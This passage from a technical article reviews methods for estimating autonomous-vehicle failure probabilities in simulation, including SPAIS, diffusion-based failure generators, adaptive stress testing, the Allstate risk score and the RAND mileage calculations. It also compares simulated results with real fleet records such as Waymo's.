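The first two choices also favour inputs that are likely in operation, though less strongly as the rounds go on. For a system that always gives the same output for the same input, the tester then evaluates the surrogate on a fine grid and adds up the nominal probability of the points where the surrogate predicts failure.

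Moss and colleagues developed the method with the aviation company Xwing. Their runway detector was a neural network that processed images from a flight simulator, and it failed when it missed a runway. Nobody knew the network's true failure probability, so they measured the method's accuracy on toy problems, some with two or three separate failure regions.

The method suits systems with few inputs. At 500 grid points per input, the runway detector's two inputs require 250,000 points, while five inputs would require about 31 trillion. The estimate also depends on the surrogate, which can miss a small failure region if no run has tested a point near it.

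### SPAIS

Delecki and colleagues returned to learned proposals, with the aim of handling long simulations. Their crosswalk test has five disturbances at each of 100 time steps, or 500 random numbers per run. State-dependent Proposal Adaptive Importance Sampling (SPAIS) avoids fitting one distribution to all 500. A neural network takes the current state and outputs a bell curve over the next five disturbances. The simulator draws from this curve, advances one step and passes the new state back to the network. Everything else in the simulation has the same probability under p and q and cancels, so the weight of a run is

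w(τ) = ∏ₜ d(xₜ | sₜ) / q(xₜ | sₜ)

where d is the nominal probability of a disturbance in that state.

The network should learn to reproduce the failure distribution, but at first it generates almost no failures to learn from. SPAIS therefore smooths the failure boundary during training. It replaces the indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold γ, with the curve

1 / (1 + exp(−(f(τ) − γ)/β)), with β = 0.01

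If f is minus the miss distance in metres and γ is zero, a miss by 5 centimetres scores 0.0067 and a miss by 10 centimetres scores 0.000045. Both runs are safe, but the closer one now counts for more. Training then works as follows:

1. Train the network to match the nominal distribution, and use it to draw a set of runs.
2. Draw an equal number of new runs from the current network, and pair each with a run in the set.
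3. For each run, multiply its nominal probability by its smoothed failure score and divide by its probability under the proposal. If the new run has the higher result, it replaces the old one. Otherwise it does so with a probability equal to the ratio of the two results.
4. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the current set more probable, and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, compute the importance sampling estimate from all the runs drawn, using the original sharp boundary.

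Step 3 is a version of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm in which each candidate is a completely new run. The sequence of runs in each place forms a Markov chain, and over many rounds the set comes to resemble the smoothed failure distribution. Every run in the set counts equally when the network is refitted, whereas in the cross-entropy method one run with a huge weight can dominate.

Delecki and colleagues compared SPAIS with three other methods on four systems. They did ten trials of each method, with 50,000 runs per trial. The table gives the average absolute error as a fraction of the true failure probability.

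| Method | Pendulum | Crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.13 |
| Reinforcement learning (2022) | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| SPAIS | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

In the crosswalk test, the true failure probability was about 0.000059, so 50,000 Monte Carlo runs produce about three crashes on average. The expected error with so few crashes is about 0.46, which suggests that Monte Carlo's error of 0.28 was low by chance. Monte Carlo would need more than a million runs to match SPAIS's error of 0.09.

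On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method pushed the pole in only one direction and underestimated the failure probability by about half. Its estimates varied little between trials, so repeating the test would not have revealed the error. SPAIS found failures in both directions because its pushes depend on which way the pole is leaning.

SPAIS's advantage over reinforcement learning is less clear. Reinforcement learning had an error of 0.47 on the pendulum, close to the 0.51 that Corso and colleagues got with one proposal in 2022. With two proposals, they got 0.10 on a pendulum with the same failure probability, and SPAIS would have only a small lead over that result.

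The "true" probabilities are themselves estimates from ten million Monte Carlo runs. The pendulum failed in about 196 of those runs, so its estimate has a relative error of about 7%, which is larger than the 6% error reported for SPAIS. The test can therefore show that SPAIS is much better than the alternatives, but not exactly how accurate it is.

All four systems also had fairly simple controllers, and their failure probabilities were between about 2 and 7 in 100,000. If the probability were one in a billion, ten million Monte Carlo runs would almost certainly contain no failures, so Delecki and colleagues could not have checked their estimates this way.

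O'Kelly and colleagues, a group outside the lab with members at Stanford, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, had already tested a full driving system in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 times over Monte Carlo. The crosswalk result for SPAIS corresponds to a somewhat larger speed-up, but on a much simpler car.

### Generating failures with diffusion models

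SPAIS uses a single bell curve in each state. If a car in some state could crash either by braking or by accelerating, the curve has to either cover both actions or miss one. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, can represent more complicated distributions. They turn random noise into a sample through a series of small corrections.

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to generate sensor errors that cause a simulated car to crash at a four-way intersection. The car enters from the south, and one other vehicle enters from any of the four roads. The model takes both vehicles' starting positions and speeds and generates errors for 23 successive observations. Training needs no recorded crashes. The model generates a batch of errors, the simulator measures how close the vehicles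 come to each other, and the model trains on the errors that brought them closest before generating the next batch.

The researchers ran about 770 million Monte Carlo simulations over three weeks to get real failures for comparison. Coverage in the table below is roughly the share of these failures with a generated failure nearby.

| Other vehicle enters from | Monte Carlo crash rate | Diffusion crash rate | Cross-entropy crash rate | Diffusion coverage | Cross-entropy coverage |
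|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | – |
| North | 0.076% | 0.48% | 1.30% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.94% | 0.69% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.60% | 1.38% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The diffusion model did best where crashes were rarest. When both vehicles came from the south, the cross-entropy method found no crashes, while more than a fifth of the diffusion model's runs ended in a crash. The diffusion model also had higher coverage in every case, though it missed more than half of the real failures for vehicles from the west. The Monte Carlo rates are a poor guide to how often real cars crash, because Wang and colleagues set the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of crashes.

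The study gives no estimate of μ from the diffusion model. Importance sampling would need the probability of the model generating each run, which has no simple formula because the model produces a run through many random corrections. The model is therefore more useful for showing engineers the different ways a car can fail than for measuring how often it fails.

A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), used generated failures to help the car avoid crashes. The researchers compressed the 1,000-step model into a single step, which cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. Coverage fell in all four cases, with the largest drop, from 0.90 to 0.20, for vehicles from the north. A planner that avoided the generated failures had 11 collisions in 130,000 runs, compared with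 29 for the Intelligent Driver Model. Both were too slow to reach their destination in time in more than 85% of runs.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski et al., 2026), a later study from Berkeley and the risk-management company DNV, addresses how far to trust an importance sampling estimate. It derives an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The method draws a fixed share of runs from the nominal distribution and the rest from a proposal aimed at failures. If the nominal share is one half, no weight can exceed 2, so the estimate can't depend on a few rarely sampled failures with enormous weights.

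They tested the bound on an adaptive cruise control system, where it approached the true failure probability faster than a standard Monte Carlo bound as the number of runs grew. But the bound needs many runs to be useful for rare failures. With 50,000 runs, a nominal share of one half and 95% confidence, their formula can't give a bound below about 0.00034, even if the proposal is excellent. That minimum is nearly six times the failure probability in the SPAIS crosswalk test.

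## How much can simulated testing establish about real vehicles?

Better sampling makes an estimate of μ more precise, but the estimate still describes a simulated car in simulated traffic. Companies that build or insure cars need to know about real cars, and several have paid for the lab's research.

### Work with Bosch, Ford and Allstate

Ford and the car-parts supplier Bosch helped fund the 2017 driver-modelling study by Kuefler and colleagues. Bosch also supported *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer, 2017), a study of how much road testing a manufacturer should do. The acknowledgements of this funding don't show that either company used the results in a car or a test programme.

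From September 2020 to June 2021, three Stanford laboratories worked on a project for the insurer Allstate with three of the company's advisers. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes the result, a set of open-source programs that test a driving policy in six risky scenarios and give it a risk score. The scenarios came from a US government database of situations that often precede crashes.

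The project compared three simple policies, none of which was commercial driving software. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and the Princeton model both react to the car ahead. The third policy was a planner that repeatedly works out the best actions for the next second or two, carries out the first one and plans again.

Crashes came from errors in the positions and speeds that the car perceived. Many simulators don't give the probability of such errors, so the researchers ran the simulator, recorded the errors and trained a neural network to estimate their distribution in each situation. They checked the network against normally distributed noise that they had added. The check showed that the network can recover a known distribution, but it involved no real sensor. The noise was also large: the report's notation is ambiguous, but even the smaller reading gives position errors at the intersections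 a standard deviation of about 3 metres, nearly the width of a lane.

The table shows how often the IDM car crashed under random testing, adaptive stress testing (AST), and AST guided by a network already trained to cause crashes. AST searches for likely failures.

| Scenario | Random testing | AST | AST with trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging | 0.16% | 10.05% | 99.96% |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.54% | 34.09% | 99.30% |
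| Car stopping on a highway | 2.16% | 8.60% | 100% |
| Head-on turn at a T-junction | 3.18% | 17.08% | 27.41% |
| Left turn at a T-junction | 10.6% | 74.9% | 99.66% |
| Pedestrian in a crosswalk | 18.86% | 69.73% | 99.86% |

The car is the same in every column, so the rise from 0.16% to 99.96% in highway merging comes from the search. Moss and colleagues call the search's failure rate "biased" for this reason. The search also changes which scenario looks more dangerous. In random testing, the head-on turn was about 20 times as dangerous as merging, but with the trained network it produced far fewer crashes than merging did. The project reported only the raw share of crashes, without importance weights to correct for the search.

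The 0.16% figure is an ordinary Monte Carlo estimate from five batches of 1,000 runs, so it rests on about eight crashes and has a relative error of roughly 35%. It is the chance of a crash once a car is in this particular merge, with this much sensor noise. Converting it to crashes per mile would require knowing how often cars meet such merges.

### A risk score that depends on its weights

The project's risk score combined seven measures. Four described the closing speed at impact: its average, its highest value, the level that only a chosen share of crashes exceeded, and the average among those crashes. The other three were the failure rate during the search, how soon the search found a crash, and the likelihood of the most likely crash. Moss and colleagues plotted the seven measures around a circle and used the enclosed area as the score. They first gave the last three measures ten times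 the weight of the speed measures, then repeated the calculation with equal weights.

| Policy | Failure rate in search | Average closing speed | Worst closing speed | Score, failures weighted tenfold | Score, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 87.7% | 1.05 | 1.52 | 74.3 | 13.2 |
| Princeton | 71.6% | 0.93 | 1.30 | 48.5 | 10.1 |
| Planner | 33.1% | 2.46 | 5.60 | 39.0 | 22.9 |

The planner crashed least often, but its crashes happened at more than twice the speed on average. It therefore has the lowest risk under one set of weights and the highest under the other. Moss and colleagues deliberately left the planner untuned to create this trade-off, and suggested that its lack of an acceleration limit may explain the high crash speeds.

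Even with equal weights, closing speed dominates the score unless someone rescales the measures, because a failure rate can't exceed 1 and the closing speeds were often several times that. The researchers left rescaling to future work, along with tests in more realistic 3D simulators.

An insurer couldn't set a premium from the score. A premium depends on the expected loss per mile, which is the crash rate multiplied by the average cost of a crash, and the score contains neither. Its failure rate is the rate at which the search found failures, and its closing speeds come from the crashes the search found, with no adjustment for how often each would occur in traffic. The project built a way to compare driving policies under stress.

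### How many road miles could simulation replace?

Counting crashes on real roads avoids these problems but takes a very long time. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how long. If a car fails with probability F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with confidence C that its failure rate is below F, it must therefore drive

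n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles without failing. For the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the first calculation gives only about 3.9 million miles for them.

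Morton and colleagues studied how evidence from other sources, including simulation, could shorten the road test. They measured driving in units of a reference distance, such as 100 million miles, and assumed that crashes are independent and happen at a constant average rate λ. The number of crashes k in one reference distance then follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

Nobody knows λ, so the model represents the tester's belief about it with a Gamma distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/β and its variance is α/β². After K crashes in N reference distances, the updated belief is simply

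Gamma(α + K, β + N)

The prior therefore works like extra driving experience, with α crashes over a distance β. The road test ends when the tester is sufficiently sure, say 95%, that λ is below a reference rate, here one crash per reference distance.

A tester with no prior information can use a flat prior, the limiting case α = 1 and β = 0. After the vehicle drives N times the reference distance without a crash, the probability that λ is below the reference rate is 1 − e^(−N), which reaches 95% when N is about 3. If the reference rate is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, this requires about 300 million miles, in line with the RAND figure.

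The next numbers are a worked illustration using the model's formulas, not results from the paper. A simulation suggests that the car crashes at half the reference rate, and the tester expresses this as a prior with α = 2 and β = 4. After N crash-free distances, the probability that the car meets the standard is

1 − (5 + N) e^(−(4 + N))

This probability reaches 95% at N ≈ 0.74, which reduces the required road test from 300 million miles to 74 million. But it is already 91% at N = 0, before the car has driven any test miles, because the prior is equivalent to observing two crashes in 400 million miles that were not actually driven.

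The saving depends on how far the tester trusts the simulation. If the tester keeps the prior's mean but halves its variance, with α = 4 and β = 8, the probability starts at 95.8% and the car needs no road test, even though neither the car nor the simulator has changed. Morton and colleagues wrote that "any serious use of the model must be able to justify the prior used".

A prior can also lengthen the test. With α = 4 and β = 4, the simulated rate equals the reference rate, and the required crash-free distance rises from 3 to about 3.75. Morton and colleagues found that, at credibility levels of 95% and above, a prior mean worse than the reference rate always increased the amount of testing required. A prior mean of 0.9, just below the reference rate, also increased it when the variance was moderate, because a substantial part of the prior still lay above the reference rate.

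The paper is mainly about how many tests a manufacturer should schedule each quarter. Its model rewards the manufacturer for establishing safety and penalises every crash during testing. A manufacturer that considers only the current quarter should stop testing once its observed crash rate exceeds the reference, unless it values success at least 1,800 times as much as avoiding one crash (at 95% credibility). If it plans over several quarters, a favourable prior can make it worthwhile to continue despite a worse record. An overly optimistic simulation could therefore cause harm both by reducing the miles required and by leading the manufacturer to discount crashes during those miles.

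### Does the simulator match the road?

How far a simulation can be trusted depends partly on whether its nominal distribution matches real driving. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows how much the mix of driving conditions can matter. In an invented example, a fleet drives in five kinds of conditions, and he initially expects the most dangerous kind to make up 10% of driving. The fleet then covers 500 miles without a crash, but drives 127 of them in the most dangerous conditions.

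The estimated crash rate falls in every condition, but the expected share of dangerous driving rises to about 23%, so the overall expected rate rises from about 0.0023 to 0.0025 crashes per mile. In a model with a single crash rate, the same 500 miles would lower the estimate.

This objection applies to Morton and colleagues' model, which has a single rate. They stated that they assumed uniform testing across all the conditions in which the car should operate, and warned that favouring some scenarios could lead to wrong conclusions. Simulation offers a partial remedy, because a tester can estimate a failure probability μᵢ for each condition and combine them:

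μ = Σ P(conditionᵢ) · μᵢ

If the mix of conditions changes, only the first factor needs updating. Within a condition, the tester can also reuse importance sampling runs by putting a different p into the weights p/q and recalculating μ, as long as the proposal covered the relevant failures. This shows how sensitive μ is to p, but the tester needs real data to determine which p is right.

Better data and models can help with that. For instance, *Simulation-based Methods for the Validation of Highly Automated Driving* (Jesenski, 2026) extends statistical scene models from simple roads to intersections.

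Events missing from the simulator are harder to deal with. If a simulator doesn't include objects falling from lorries, no sampling method can find the crashes they cause. Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner argued in 2016 that engineers can't test an automated vehicle completely, and Morton and colleagues accepted that the space of driving situations is too large for that.

Road testing can reveal events that the simulator omits, but RAND's arithmetic on test mileage applies here too. If a car drives N miles without a crash of a kind the simulator omits, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such crashes is about 3/N. Showing that they happen less than once in 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one, however accurate the simulator is otherwise. Testers can learn faster by looking for the unmodelled events themselves instead of waiting for crashes, since a car will get past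 most strange objects without hitting them.

Finding crashes in simulation and fixing their causes may also do little for safety on the road. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an old IBM study in which more than 60% of software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing many of these can help less than fixing one fault that often causes failures.

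They also show that neither scenario tests nor ordinary driving is always better at finding the faults that matter. If a tester divides the runs equally among ten scenarios and the only fault is in one that makes up 1% of driving, that scenario gets ten times as many runs as it would in ordinary driving. If it makes up half of driving, it gets a fifth as many. AST partly addresses this concern by favouring likely failures. Estimating μ before and after a fix would measure the improvement directly, at least in simulation.

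### Measuring the gap between simulated and real results

Unrealistic sensors and vehicle dynamics can make a simulator wrong even when its traffic is realistic. Zhao and colleagues at Warwick, Chalmers and City St George's, University of London, propose a test called Risk Estimation Fidelity. A simulator passes if, with confidence of at least 1 − α, its estimated failure probability is within a tolerance ε of the estimate from real tests (this α is unrelated to the Gamma parameter).

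In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road tests, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulations, or 2.25%. To pass, the simulator's rate must be within two percentage points of the real rate, with at least 95% confidence. It fails because the calculated confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulations raises the confidence to 91%, still too low. The testers then improve the simulator, which passes with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs. They then run 50,000 simulations and find a near-miss rate of 2.83%. Sampling error is now tiny, but they must still add the two-point tolerance on each side, so the range for the real rate is 0.7% to 5.0%, with 90% confidence.

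The 500 road tests alone give a 90% range of about 2.1% to 4.7%, by the same bell-curve approximation, so the simulations add nothing in this example. A smaller tolerance would make them useful, but certifying it takes more road data. This is much harder for fatal crashes, because ε would have to be smaller than one crash in tens of millions of miles. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation breaks down when failures are very rare and suggest a Bayesian version as future work.

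A more practical approach, taken in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026), uses the simulator to decide what to test on the real system. Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone, who co-wrote the paper, had advised the Allstate project. The method runs many simulations and a few tests of the target system, which take more resources. It learns how the two differ and chooses the next tests where the corrected prediction is worst, while also favouring scenarios unlike those already tested. Across several tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as the alternatives.

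Parashar and colleagues provide limited evidence about real driving. Their driving-planner test compared a simulation that replayed recorded driving with one in which the planner's actions affected what happened next. Another test paired real road images with synthetic copies, but it examined only whether a perception system detected vehicles. They also set out to find varied failures, so their method improves the search for faults but does not estimate how often they occur (μ).

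Each software update changes the system under test, so a crash rate measured on last year's software doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to this year's. Morton and colleagues included an "innovation bonus" that lets the expected crash rate improve or worsen between quarters, but its size is another assumption that must be justified.

Simulation has an advantage over road driving for testing updates, because engineers can rerun the same tests on every version, while road mileage takes months or years to build up again. The Allstate report describes a form of AST that looks for situations in which one version fails and the other doesn't. This can expose a fault that an update introduced, even if the simulator is too crude to give a believable crash rate.

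### What driverless fleets have shown

When RAND published its calculation, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles through June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human benchmarks, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, regardless of fault.

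Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark predicts. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030, a gap far too large to be chance. An earlier update (Waymo, 2026) covered 220 million miles through March and gave similar results, with 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed.

This fleet has now driven enough miles in these places to support, without a simulated failure probability, the claim that its driverless cars have fewer injury crashes and fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

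The mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths alone. By RAND's formula, even with no fatal crashes, 270 million miles is just short of the distance needed to show that a car matches the US death rate. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the two updates. At that pace, it would take more than 40 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20%.

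The record also doesn't necessarily apply to other companies, other roads or future software. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The crash totals combine all the software versions used over those miles, so they describe Waymo's past average better than its latest release.

This evidence came from cars that were already carrying passengers. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" on its safety page and says it uses a separate methodology to judge whether its system is ready. A new company has no such record when it first asks to remove the safety driver, so it must rely more on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

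Regulators have to decide how much weight to give simulation. Popov writes that some seem to support an approach in which a company turns fairly few real scenarios into a large set of synthetic ones and argues from those that its car is safe. He objects that this argument leaves out statistical confidence and so can't be used to estimate how many deaths or injuries to expect. Failure probability estimation is designed to produce that kind of number. To accept one as evidence, a regulator would need a rule for how closely simulated and real results must agree and how many road miles simulation can replace.
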